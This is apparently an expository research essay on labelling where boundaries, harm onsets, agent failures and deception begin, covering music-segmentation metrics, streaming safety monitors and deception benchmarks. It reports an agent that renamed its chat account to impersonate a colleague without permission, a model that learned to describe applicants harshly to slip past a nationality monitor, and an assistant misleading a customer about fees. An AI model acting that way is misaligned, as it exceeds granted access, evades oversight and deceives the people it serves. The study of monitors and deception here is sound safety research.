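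The experiments by Nieto and colleagues show that two programs with the same F-measure can differ in ways that listeners care about. They don't justify the paper's conclusion that the F-measure is "perceptually irrelevant", because the versions in each pair were chosen to have nearly equal F-measures. Listeners would presumably still prefer a program with an F-measure of 0.9 to one with 0.3. Later work sometimes reports the listeners' preference backwards. McFee and colleagues, for example, cite it as a preference for too many boundaries over too few.

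The test may also have favoured missing boundaries. An extra boundary made an audible noise in the wrong place, while a missing one made no sound, and Nieto and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the ratings. They nevertheless suggest giving precision more weight, with the formula

F(α) = (1 + α²)PR / (α²P + R)

where α = 1 gives the ordinary F-measure and a smaller α favours precision. They chose α = 0.58, which raised the high-precision versions in the second experiment to 0.72 and lowered the high-recall versions to 0.59. They warn that this value probably fits their small dataset too closely. It would also be a poor default for detecting harm, where missing a case can cost more than a false alarm.

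In *Quality Assessment of DNN-Based Algorithms for Music Boundary Detection* (2025), Azmat, Su and Hsu trained three small neural networks on SALAMI and asked ten music experts to rate each network's boundaries from 1 to 10. They compared these ratings with precision, recall, F-measure and information gain. Information gain measures how far the distribution of timing errors is from uniform, so it is high when the errors cluster around one value and zero when they spread evenly. It needs no fixed window, but a program that was always exactly two seconds late would also score well.

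For one network, information gain had the strongest correlation with the ratings, at 0.60. Other scores did better for the other two networks, and the paper's figures for information gain's lead are not fully consistent, so the study doesn't establish which score is best in general.

The experts accepted 89 per cent of the individual sections that this network found, but in the main test only 50 per cent of its boundaries matched SALAMI's annotations within half a second, and 70 per cent within 3 seconds. Some of the network's apparent errors may therefore be boundaries that another listener would accept. The experts may also have been lenient because they were checking an answer instead of producing their own.

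Sometimes the purpose of the labels shows which errors matter. An audio editor can cut a recording anywhere in the pause between two words without losing speech. Vaidya and colleagues therefore count no error for a boundary inside the pause. For a boundary outside the pause, the error is the amount of speech that the cut removes or wrongly includes.

### Partial credit for near misses

With a 3-second window, an error of 2.9 seconds earns full credit and one of 3.1 seconds earns none. Rodríguez-López and Volk look for gentler scores in research on dividing text into topics, where WindowDiff is a standard measure. WindowDiff slides a window along the text and, at each position, compares how many boundaries the program and the annotator have inside it. The error is the share of positions at which the two counts differ:

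WindowDiff = (number of positions where the counts differ) / (number of positions)

In the savings transcript, a window three turns long has eight possible positions across the ten turns. If a detector fires at turn 5 and a reader marked turn 7, their boundary counts differ at four of the eight positions, so the error is 0.5. If the reader had marked turn 6, the error would be 0.25, so the detector gets partial credit for being close.

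Scored against the reader who marked turn 7, a detector that marks no boundaries has an error of 0.375, because the counts differ only at the three window positions that include turn 7. WindowDiff therefore gives it a better score than a detector that marks the boundary two turns early. Rodríguez-López and Volk list a bias towards few boundaries among WindowDiff's known flaws. WindowDiff also penalises errors near the start and end too lightly, and its scores are hard to compare when researchers use different window lengths.

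Boundary edit distance avoids some of these problems by counting the changes needed to turn one set of boundaries into the other. Adding or deleting a boundary costs one full edit. Moving a boundary a short way costs part of an edit, and the cost grows with the distance. If A is the number of additions and deletions, T the number of moves, w(T) their total cost and M the number of exact matches, the similarity score is

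1 − (A + w(T)) / (A + T + M)

Rodríguez-López and Volk tried WindowDiff and boundary edit distance on invented examples with two true boundaries. WindowDiff gave the same score whether a program missed a boundary, added an extra one or misplaced one slightly. Boundary edit distance gave 0.5 for the missed boundary, 0.67 for the extra one and 0.75 for the misplaced one, which fits the intuition that a slight misplacement is the smallest of these errors.

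If a two-turn move counts as half an edit, a detector that marks turn 5 in the savings transcript scores 1 against each of the two readers who marked that turn, 0.5 against each reader who marked turn 3 or turn 7, and 0 against the reader who marked nothing. The score falls gradually with distance instead of dropping to 0 at the edge of a window, but the evaluator still has to choose how far a boundary can move before it counts as a different one.

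Neither measure can show whether an unmatched boundary is an error. Rodríguez-López and Volk argue that it is unclear what counts as a complete miss when only a few people have annotated the music, because other listeners might have marked that boundary. They suggest asking annotators to note which cues they followed and how clear each boundary is, so that missing a faint one is penalized less. In the savings transcript, such notes would explain why a detector that ignores omissions disagrees with the reader at turn 3.

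### Comparing analyses at different scales

A wider window does not help when two annotators divide a piece into units of different sizes. McFee and colleagues developed the L-measure, which compares descriptions with several levels. The top level is the whole piece, the next might be large sections, and the one below short phrases. Labels at each level show which parts are alike.

For any two moments, the L-measure finds the deepest level at which they share a label. The deeper that level, the more alike the annotator considers the two moments. The measure then takes moments in threes. Whenever an annotator treats moment t as more like u than like v, the triple (t, u, v) goes into a list. With one list from the reference and another from the program or second annotator, the scores are:

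- L-precision: the share of triples in the second list that are also in the reference list
- L-recall: the share of triples in the reference list that are also in the second list
- L-measure: the harmonic mean of the two

Suppose one reader of the savings transcript labels everything from turn 3 onward as deceptive and also labels the omission, the claim and the denial within it as separate acts. Another reader marks only one long deceptive pitch from turn 3. Both group turn 5 more closely with turn 7 than with turn 1, so they agree on that triple even though one marked more boundaries. A third reader, who thinks deception starts at turn 7, groups turn 5 with turn 1 instead, which reverses the order. The L-measure can therefore stay high when readers differ in how finely they divide the transcript, but it falls when they disagree about where deception begins.

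The L-measure does the same on real music. In the SALAMI recording where one annotator's large sections resembled the other's small ones, label agreement was 0.65 at the large scale and 0.19 at the small scale, but the L-measure was 0.89. On another recording, label agreement was 0.35 at the large scale and 0.44 at the small scale, and the L-measure was 0.24. McFee and colleagues judged those two analyses to be genuinely incompatible.

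The L-measure can also be low merely because one annotator did not give separate labels to sections that the other distinguished. On one recording it was 0.39 for this reason, although agreement was 0.80 at both scales. The measure also does not count a boundary between neighbouring sections with the same label, such as two verses in a row. Likewise, if a reader labels two successive acts simply as "deceptive", the measure does not count the boundary between them.

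### Human agreement as a ceiling

If annotators agree only part of the time, a program that disagrees with one of them may not be wrong. Researchers therefore often treat human agreement as the best score a program can be expected to reach. McFee, Nieto and Bello (2015), in *Hierarchical Evaluation of Segment Boundary Detection*, compared pairs of annotators on 410 SALAMI tracks using a boundary-only forerunner of the L-measure, and suggested a ceiling of about 70 per cent.

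An average doesn't show how agreement varies between songs, so McFee and colleagues later compared whole distributions. They scored each program against every annotator of a song and compared those scores with the annotators' scores against each other. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and is near 0 when they are alike and near 1 when they barely overlap. The aim is for a program to agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, without anyone deciding which annotator is right.

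A program can reach human level on one score and fall short on others. Tralie and McFee (2019), in *Enhanced Hierarchical Music Structure Annotations via Feature Level Similarity Fusion*, built a program with an average L-recall of 0.658 on 884 songs, almost the same as the 0.664 between annotators. But its L-precision was only 0.447, against 0.664 between annotators, which lowered its L-measure to 0.525, against 0.654. The program described each song at nine levels of detail, while the annotators had used two. More levels make it easier to include the distinctions people drew, but also add many they did not. Tralie and McFee consider precision unreliable for this reason and focus on recall, though recall alone favours programs that describe more levels.

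A program might produce exactly the same overall distribution of scores as the annotators, yet fail on songs that listeners agree on and do well on songs they disagree on. Comparing the scores song by song would reveal this.

### Scoring a detector on the savings transcript

Suppose a detector predicts a boundary at turn 5 of the savings transcript, where four readers marked turns 3, 5, 5 and 7 and the fifth marked nothing. Because there is only one boundary to find, precision, recall and F-measure are all 1 against a reader the detector matches and all 0 against a reader who marked a turn outside the window. The simplest approach is therefore to count how many readers the detector matches and compare this with how many pairs of readers match each other.

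| Window | Readers the detector matches | Pairs of readers who match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 turns | 2 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| 1 turn | 2 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 turns | 4 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| 4 turns | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

The detector beats average human agreement with every window, but it may not be better than the readers at recognizing deception. A detector that always fired halfway through a ten-turn conversation would get the same results on this transcript.

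A detector can match annotators more often than they match each other if it predicts the middle of their marks. Suppose the marks scatter independently around a central point with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two annotators' marks then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ, because both marks vary. If the detector always gives the central point, its difference from an annotator's mark has a standard deviation of only σ. If the scatter is normally distributed and marks within σ of each other count as a match, the detector matches 68 per cent of annotators, while two annotators match each other only 52 per cent of the time.

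Part of the detector's lead comes from how the scores are calculated. The detector and two of the five readers all marked turn 5. With a window of 0 turns, the detector matches two of five readers, or 40 per cent, but each of those two readers matches only one of the other four, or 25 per cent, because readers aren't compared with themselves. If the detector is scored against the same four people as one of these readers, both get 25 per cent. It would therefore be fair to say that the detector does as well as the most central readers, but not that it outperforms people.

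Testing the detector on edited transcripts would reveal more than its agreement score does. If a tester removed the unsupported claim from turn 5, a reader who had objected to it would probably mark the false denial at turn 7 instead. A detector that had learned to mark the middle would still mark turn 5.

A window can even give credit for a turn that no reader chose. With a window of 1 turn, a detector that fires at turn 4 matches the reader who chose turn 3 and the two who chose turn 5, so it scores three out of five, more than a detector that fires at turn 5. Windows suit marks that scatter around a point, as in the speech recordings. When readers choose separate acts, it makes more sense to require an exact match with one of the turns they chose.

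Even a window as long as the whole conversation cannot match turn 5 to a reader who marks no boundary, so a detector that predicts a boundary can match at most four of the five readers. For the reader who marks none, precision is 0 and recall is undefined (0 divided by 0) because there were no boundaries to find. If the detector predicts no boundary either, precision is undefined too, although the detector and the reader agree completely. An evaluator has to add a rule that counts this case as agreement, and a detector that predicts no boundary then matches one of the five readers.

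Giving separate scores for whether a boundary exists and where it lies avoids these problems. Vaidya and colleagues do this when a transcript contains words that nobody said. Their program can report that a word is missing from the recording, and they score those reports separately from the timing of words that are there. On the savings transcript, a detector that fires at turn 5 matches four of the five readers in finding deception. It fires at the exact turn chosen by two of those four, and within two turns of the one chosen by each of them. A developer who published only the within-two-turns figure would report perfect agreement, even though one reader sees no deception in the transcript.

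## When does harm or failure begin in a transcript?

Chatbots usually show a reply while they are still generating it. If a monitor checks only complete replies, it flags harmful text after the user has read it. If the developer holds each reply back until the check is over, the user has to wait. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) avoids both problems with a small model that estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word), the probability that the text so far is unsafe. When the estimate passes a threshold, the application can cut the reply off.

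Developers need an onset to train such a monitor. If the onset is token o, every token before o is labeled 0 and every token from o onward is labeled 1. The onset therefore determines the label for every prefix, which is the text up to a given token. Developers who have only a label for the whole reply can train a monitor to be right at the last token. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents another streaming monitor, argues that this encourages late alarms.

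Testers also need to mark where harm or failure begins, because a monitor can judge a transcript correctly but at the wrong time. Besides ordinary misses and false alarms, Lenin and colleagues count two timing errors: stopping a partial output that would have stayed safe, and flagging unsafe text only after the user has seen it.

The start of a reply often doesn't reveal how it will end. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. An annotator can read the whole reply before marking where harm begins, but a monitor has only the text so far. The mark can mean that the text is already harmful or that it will probably become harmful, so two annotators who agree about every sentence may still mark different points. A monitor trained on marks of the second kind will stop more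 harm before it appears, but it will also cut off more harmless replies.

### Three ways to place the onset

Few people can say which token makes a reply harmful, and labeling thousands of replies token by token would be slow, so developers have automated it.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a method that combines a forecast with a judgment of the text so far. The team started with replies that already had an overall label of "unsafe" or "controversial" (its term for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application). From each token in a reply, several language models wrote k different continuations, and a guard model judged each completed reply. A token passed this test if

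(completed replies judged unsafe or controversial) / k ≥ 0.85

The team chose 85 per cent because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments. However, language models sometimes produce harmful text after a harmless opening, so this test can flag a token while the text is still harmless. The team therefore also had a large judge model decide whether each flagged prefix was already unsafe, with instructions to ignore what might come next. The onset is the first token that passes both tests. Every token after it gets the reply's overall label.

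Since both tests have to agree, the continuations can only delay the onset past the first prefix that the judge labels unsafe, or rule it out. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the monitor trained on these labels, therefore learns mainly from text that one model already labels harmful, despite the forecasting. The result also depends on which models write the continuations, because models that often refuse would bring the share of unsafe continuations below 85 per cent.

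HaloGuard defines the onset of harm as the first character of the earliest span that makes the reply unsafe under a written policy. If a reply begins by refusing and then gives a forbidden procedure, the onset is where the procedure starts. In the first phase of training, a judge model quoted the offending span and a program located the quote in the reply.

For the second phase, Lenin and colleagues generated many of the harmful replies in two pieces, a safe opening and a harmful continuation, so that they knew where the second began. They paired every harmful reply with a safe reply to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length. They call the resulting onsets exact, but they know only the position of the join exactly. The harm may begin later, because the harmful piece may start with a few innocent words, or earlier, because a strict reader may think the opening had already gone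 too far.

In the first phase of training, mistakes on tokens within 16 positions of a mid-reply onset counted five times as much as other mistakes, and in the second phase they counted three times as much. Firing even slightly late counted as a mistake. The weighting teaches the monitor when to fire, but where annotators would dispute the onset, it gives the most weight to the least certain labels.

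Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, label individual words instead. To build their dataset, FineHarm, they had a language model mark each sentence of a reply as harmful or harmless. In each harmful sentence, a program then marked only the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful.

Li, Sheng and colleagues had first tried two other methods. One compared a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of it and marked the words to which the two gave very different probabilities. The other asked a language model to make the reply harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words. They checked the results by hand and found neither method reliable. They also trained the same small detector on all three sets of labels. Its F-measure, averaged over harmful and harmless replies, was 0.98 with the part-of-speech labels, 0.93 with the deletions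 and 0.90 with the probabilities. These scores measure how well the detector recognised harmful replies, not whether it marked the right words in them.

The FineHarm dataset doesn't mark a single point where harm begins. The monitor trained on it stops a reply after it counts a set number of harmful tokens (four in the main experiments). Raising that number from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The operator can choose how much suspicious text to tolerate, but the count still depends on a grammatical rule that selected which words to label harmful.

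### One reply, four onsets

Suppose a user wants to get out of work, and the developer's policy forbids helping people lie to their employers. The chatbot replies: "Employers can ask for proof of illness. Lying about it could cost you your job. If you still want a day off, here is how to fake an illness. Ring early, sound hoarse and say you have a fever."

FineHarm's instructions to its sentence-labelling model include an example in which a sentence that only announces harmful steps counts as harmful. The third sentence would therefore probably count too, and the first harmful word would be its first verb, "want", although wanting a day off is harmless. Under HaloGuard's rule, harm begins at "Ring", where the procedure starts.

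Under the Qwen Team's method, most continuations would probably be harmful once the reply has promised to explain how to fake an illness. But the judge model might not label anything unsafe until "hoarse", when the user gets the first usable advice. Li, Wu and colleagues used a language model to find the first harmful word in their own data, and their method might pick "fake" here.

| Rule | Likely onset | Position among the 39 words |
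|---|---|---|
| FineHarm: first noun, verb or adjective in a harmful sentence | "want" | 19 |
| Kelp's analysis: first harmful word | "fake" | 27 |
| HaloGuard: start of the earliest span that makes the reply unsafe | "Ring" | 30 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream: first token that passes both tests | "hoarse" | 33 |

A gap of 14 words matters little to the user, who would lose or gain one line of text, but it matters more when developers compare monitors. A monitor that fires at "Ring" is on time by HaloGuard's rule, three words early by the Qwen Team's, and eleven words late by FineHarm's.

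Rules that require annotators to mark words or spans also work poorly for omissions. At turn 3 of the savings transcript, the assistant leaves out a fee. There is no text to mark for the omission, so an annotator who agrees that harm starts there would have to mark a nearby sentence that is true in itself.

### Does harm start with the first word?

Two of these projects measured how often harm begins at the start of a reply and got almost opposite results. Li, Wu and colleagues found the first harmful word among the first ten words in 1.25 per cent of their samples. In HaloGuard's first phase, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe replies, or 97.8 per cent, counted as harmful from the first token.

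Kelp's replies came from ten widely used open models trained to follow instructions. Such models often put a caveat or an introduction before anything harmful. Many of HaloGuard's harmful replies came from models with reduced safety training, which, according to Lenin and colleagues, tend to start answering immediately.

The definitions differ as well. A reply might open "You can get a paid day off whenever you like by pretending to be ill." A judge who quotes the whole sentence as the offending span puts the onset at the first character, while one who looks for the first harmful word would probably choose "pretending", the twelfth word, which would put the reply outside Kelp's 1.25 per cent. Applying both definitions to the same replies would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the models. Until someone does that, neither figure can be used as a general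 estimate of how soon harm begins.

Both teams' monitors nevertheless depend on these patterns. Kelp's training treats the first ten tokens of every reply as harmless, gives the last ten the reply's overall label, and discourages the estimated risk from falling in between. Li, Wu and colleagues cite the 1.25 per cent to show that this is reasonable for most replies, while acknowledging exceptions. Treating the first ten tokens as harmless would mislabel the opening of nearly every harmful reply in HaloGuard's first-phase data, at least by HaloGuard's definition.

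Nearly all the harmful replies in HaloGuard's first-phase data were harmful from the first token, so a monitor could do well using only the user's request. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of replies. Each pair answered one prompt, with one reply that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. After the first phase, the monitor correctly fired on only the harmful reply in just 13.9 per cent of pairs. It fired on both replies in 45.8 per cent and on neither in 40.4 per cent, and it never fired on the safe reply alone. On the harmful replies, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began, which a test of only the final verdict would have counted as correct.

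Training on the second-phase pairs made the monitor's judgements depend more on the reply, with some loss of overall performance. In an earlier round, a model trained further on such pairs identified 72.6 per cent of onsets. Averaging its weights with those of the first-phase model reduced this to 47.6 per cent but raised the overall F-measure from 76.3 to 81.0. Lenin and colleagues released an averaged model, and they suggest that developers who care most about stopping harm early may prefer a different mix. They also warn that the test pairs came from the same process as the second-phase training data, which favours models trained on that data.

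For languages other than English, HaloGuard's training data labeled each reply as a whole and did not mark the onset of harm. Training still required a label for every token, so the multilingual monitor learned to treat every unsafe reply as unsafe from its first token. Leaving out the onset therefore did not make the training neutral about where harm begins.

### Which step made an agent fail?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes actions over many steps. When an agent fails, developers want to know where it went wrong so that they can fix the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question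 to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

Three readers of the same log agree about what happened but might disagree about when the failure began. One might say it began when the agent renamed the account, because it had no permission. Another might choose the message to the wrong person, and a third might think the run was still recoverable until the agent had waited too long without checking.

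Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, settle such questions with a counterfactual test. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts by teams of agents to answer practical questions. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose someone replaces the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, leaves the earlier steps alone and lets the later ones change, and let Z(t) be the new outcome. Step t is a decisive error if the original run failed and the corrected one succeeds. If several steps meet this condition, the label goes to the earliest:

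t* = min{t : Z = 1 and Z(t) = 0}

Which step is labeled as the start of the failure depends on what happens after a step is corrected. Zhang and colleagues specify that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Suppose an agent makes a trivial slip at step 2 and an unrelated fatal mistake at step 8. If correcting step 2 also makes every later action correct, the run succeeds, so the slip counts as decisive. It then gets the label because it came before the fatal mistake.

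A developer could instead correct step 2 and let the agents continue as normal. The mistake at step 8 would then probably still happen, so only step 8 would be decisive. But if a run contained two unrelated fatal mistakes, correcting either one would leave the other, and the run would have no decisive error. Language models also vary between attempts, so a correction might lead to success in only six out of ten reruns. Someone would then have to decide whether that was enough, much as the Qwen Team had to choose 85 per cent.

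Three experts on AI agents labelled the logs. They divided the logs among themselves, and each marked the agent responsible, the decisive step and the reason, noting any answers they were unsure of. Each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. The three discussed those cases until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Each expert then reviewed another's labels, and they discussed any problems until they agreed. The work took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log.

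Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same agents and steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was best at finding the agent when it was shown the whole log at once, and it picked the right one 53.5 per cent of the time. It was best at finding the step when it was shown the log one step at a time, but it picked the right one only 14.2 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, were not consistently better. All these models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. A better model would still lose marks whenever it chose a step that one of the experts had defended before the discussion settled on another.

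Some tests used a tolerance window, which counted an answer as correct if it fell within a set number of steps of the labelled one. On the 58 logs from a hand-built team of agents, a five-step window raised accuracy to 43 per cent for the whole-log method and 34 per cent for the one-step-at-a-time method. The one-step-at-a-time method had been ahead with a one-step window.

Zhang and colleagues did not apply this window to the other 126 logs, which have at most ten steps, because it would have inflated the scores. A program that always answered "step 5" would never be more than five steps off on a ten-step log. The hand-built team's logs have the same problem to a lesser degree, since half of them have 32 steps or fewer and the shortest has five. In a 32-step log, a window of five steps on each side covers 11 steps, about a third of the log, so a score of 34 per cent may be little better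 than always guessing the middle.

### The earliest deviation and the decisive error

For 88 of the Who&When runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues compared the experts' labels with the origin of the failure, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final result. In 37 of the runs (42 per cent), the origin came before the step the experts had marked as decisive.

Wang, Wen and colleagues expected the origin and the decisive step to differ, because the origin is where the error entered and the decisive step is where a correction would have prevented the failure. They count a difference as a real disagreement only when the origin comes after the decisive step. But the experts were supposed to mark the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and correcting the origin should often have done that. Where the two differ, the experts may sometimes have marked the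 last point at which the agents could have recovered, or the mistake that seemed most serious. In other runs, correcting the origin may not have been enough because an unrelated mistake came later.

The origins may also be wrong. Anthropic's model Claude chose them by following a written protocol, with a separate instance for each run, and did not see the experts' labels. In a pilot on 20 runs, the annotators disagreed about what kind of fault had occurred until the researchers added a decision tree, and the protocol's categories did not fit the logs in 14 respects. In the full study, Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 runs, medium for 55 and low for 2. Only one instance read each run, so nobody knows how often another reader would have chosen the same origin.

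Even when the origin of an error is correctly identified, the right point for an alarm may come later. In the full set of 95 failed runs, which included seven from another collection, the origin typically came 18 per cent of the way through, and the gap between it and the visible failure was typically 67 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in most of those nobody acted on it. A developer needs to know the origin to improve the agent's planning, but training a monitor to raise an alarm there could teach it to guess, because it may have no grounds for one until the contradicting evidence appears.

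### What happens to the disputed cases

When a dataset records one onset per transcript, its users can rarely tell which onsets people disputed. The Qwen Team wanted human labels to test how quickly its monitor raised an alarm, but annotators seldom agreed on individual tokens. The team asked them to mark the earliest unsafe or controversial sentence instead, then dropped the replies on which they were inconsistent. On the 813 ordinary replies that remained, the monitor's first alarm fell inside the marked sentence nearly 86 per cent of the time. This figure describes the monitor's timing only where people agreed about the onset. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't give the number of replies dropped, so readers can't tell how common such agreement was.

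Li, Sheng and colleagues built FineHarm from 43,628 replies that already had an overall label, and filtered out about a third because their sentence labels were inconsistent with it. A harmless reply stayed only if the language model labelled none of its sentences harmful. The final dataset contains 91 per cent of the original harmful replies but only 55 per cent of the harmless ones. If the filter accounts for all the missing harmless replies, the model labelled at least one sentence harmful in nearly half the replies that had been judged harmless overall. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but others probably marked borderline material. The test set came from the same filtered data, so the monitor's high scores don't show how it handles such replies.

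Lenin and colleagues, who developed HaloGuard, were more open about disagreement. When two judge models disagreed about a first-phase reply, the team marked it as contested, gave it no onset and left it out of the training loss. This avoids teaching the monitor false certainty but gives it no guidance on the hardest replies. In testing, the team reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of the monitor. It attributed 19 per cent to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18 per cent to differences between the benchmarks' policies and its own, with some errors counted under both.

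Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who work independently. The Qwen Team locates onsets using a guard model and a judge that are both Qwen models, and other Qwen models labelled much of the guard model's training data. If these models apply similar standards for harm, they can agree on an onset that many people would reject. Li, Wu and colleagues report that the model they used to find the first harmful words matched human labels 97 per cent of the time, but those labels applied to whole replies, not to positions within them.

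The Who&When experts' discussions probably removed some labeling errors, because an expert who had missed a line in a log could learn about it from the others. They may also have removed reasonable disagreements over which mistake mattered most, a judgment Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective. Uncertain and obvious cases get the same kind of label, which gives an agent, a step and an explanation. When the first expert felt sure, the second checked that expert's answer, so the dataset can't show how often two experts would have independently chosen the same step.

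The required format can also leave out how a run ended. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a simple text search to find that 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-built team had ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The agents may well have made serious mistakes earlier in those runs, but the experts had to name an agent and a step for every failure, and neither label could record that the software had supplied the answer.

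## Why is deception harder to label than harm?

Annotators can often label harm by asking what a text could do. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, are dangerous whether the writer meant harm or copied them without thinking. Most definitions of deception also depend on what the speaker believed or was trying to achieve, and a transcript may show neither. Two annotators can agree on every sentence of the savings transcript, including which are false, and still disagree about whether the assistant deceived anyone.

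Some harm labels also depend on hidden facts. The meaning of a reclaimed slur, for example, depends on who wrote it. Someone could look up the writer's identity, but it is often unclear what evidence would show what a language model believed or wanted.

### Three definitions

The narrowest common definition of deception covers only lying, or stating something one believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. This definition can include true but misleading statements, and it excludes false statements made without that aim.

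*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of deception that includes omissions. Under this definition, an agent is deceptive if it has private information that others need and neither shares it nor uses it to help them.

| Definition | Turn 3: leaves out a fee | Turn 5: says most customers are happy, without evidence | Turn 7: denies an exit charge that exists |
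|---|---|---|---|
| Stating what one believes false | No, because it states nothing about the fee | Only if it believes most customers are unhappy | Only if it believes there is a charge |
| Trying to cause a false belief to gain an end | Only if it hid the fee to help the sale | Only if it meant to mislead the customer to help the sale | Only if it meant to mislead the customer to help the sale |
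| Misleading by omission as well as by statement | Yes, if it knew the fee and the customer needed to be told | Yes, if it leaves a false impression that evidence exists | Yes, if it knew of the charge |

If the assistant has no idea whether customers are happy, it isn't lying at turn 5, because it doesn't believe its statement is false. At turn 7, it might be repeating an outdated product sheet. Deception could begin at any of the three turns, or not at all, depending on the definition and the missing facts.

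The choice of definition can greatly change the measured rate of deception. Casey and colleagues had four AI agents choose among four rooms in a game. Three rooms held food, which was worth most to an agent that had a room to itself, and any agent that chose the fourth lost a point. One agent knew which room to avoid, and the others did not know that anyone had this information. The informed agent's behaviour counted as deceptive in 73 per cent of 392 runs. In most of those, it proposed the bad room to another agent, kept silent, or endorsed a plan that would put someone there. Only one run was classed as making a false statement, and three as offering to take the bad room and then going elsewhere. If only lying counted as deception, the rate could therefore be close to 1 per cent, unless some of the proposals also came with false statements.

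Omissions also raise the question of what a speaker owes a listener. A player who keeps a secret in a competitive game arguably deceives nobody, because the other players have no right to the information. A customer about to buy a savings product has a much stronger claim to be told about its fees. Annotators who disagree about whether the customer is owed that information will disagree about turn 3, even if they know exactly what the assistant believed.

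### Habit, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practical account of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict what it does. People watching a dog can usually guess that it wants food, then work out from its behaviour whether it has noticed any. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, they also have no actions to compare with its words.

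Strategic deception is hard to distinguish from a conditioned response. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out to play. It may understand that whining misleads its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a conditioned response.

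Smith and colleagues describe a similar case in AI. Developers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It could have been planning to hide its reasons or have acquired a habit of harsher wording. They think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell which it was.

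A tester could test the savings assistant the same way by rerunning turn 7 with a customer who says she has read the full list of charges. If the assistant still denies the exit charge, it is probably not adjusting to what she believes. If it admits the charge, it may be adjusting to her beliefs, or it may have learned a second habit for customers who mention the list. The tester would need many variations to separate these explanations, and the original transcript contains none of them.

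The customer pays the charge either way, so a bank may reasonably care little whether the deception is habitual or strategic. Smith and colleagues accept that habitual deception does damage. They focus on strategic deception because developers can often measure a habit and train it away, whereas a model that deceives strategically might behave well whenever it detects a test.

Role-play creates another ambiguity. MASK, a benchmark of honesty released in 2025, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and pulse, and assured him that everything was secure. MASK's procedure would label this dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the situation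 to be real. Most of the models they asked rated MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking about plausibility may itself have made the models suspicious.

An actor who says false things on stage deceives nobody because the audience knows it is a play. But if a bank told the savings assistant to play a star salesman and the customer didn't know, the customer could come away with false beliefs about the product. An annotator therefore needs to know whether there was a fiction and who knew about it.

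A prompt may also change what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. By contrast, when they told it to stop role-playing after a MASK scenario, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity. They doubt that Gemini was simply obeying the prompt, because the effect disappeared when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. But an obedient model might also stop pretending when asked and keep an identity it had been given as fact, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Gemini's belief changed.

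The same doubt applies to the savings transcript. If the bank stated in its hidden instructions that the product had no exit charge, the assistant's denial at turn 7 contradicted the contract but was consistent with everything it had been told. The customer was misled, but it may have been the bank rather than the assistant that deceived her.

### One statement or the whole transcript

MASK avoids some of these difficulties by checking only whether the model's response contradicts one proposition chosen for each scenario. Smith and colleagues compared MASK's labels with those of a language-model rater that read the whole transcript and judged whether the tested model had lied. Agreement was generally low, though it varied between parts of the benchmark. In one part where the prompt supplied the relevant facts, the rater often found lies in responses that MASK labelled honest.

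In one example, an assistant worked for a church that had a rodent infestation. A visitor asked whether the staff knew of any rodents, and the assistant admitted that they did. MASK checked the response against the proposition that the staff knew, so it labelled the response honest. But the assistant also invented details, including that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company was dealing with them. The full-transcript rater labelled the response deceptive because of these details.

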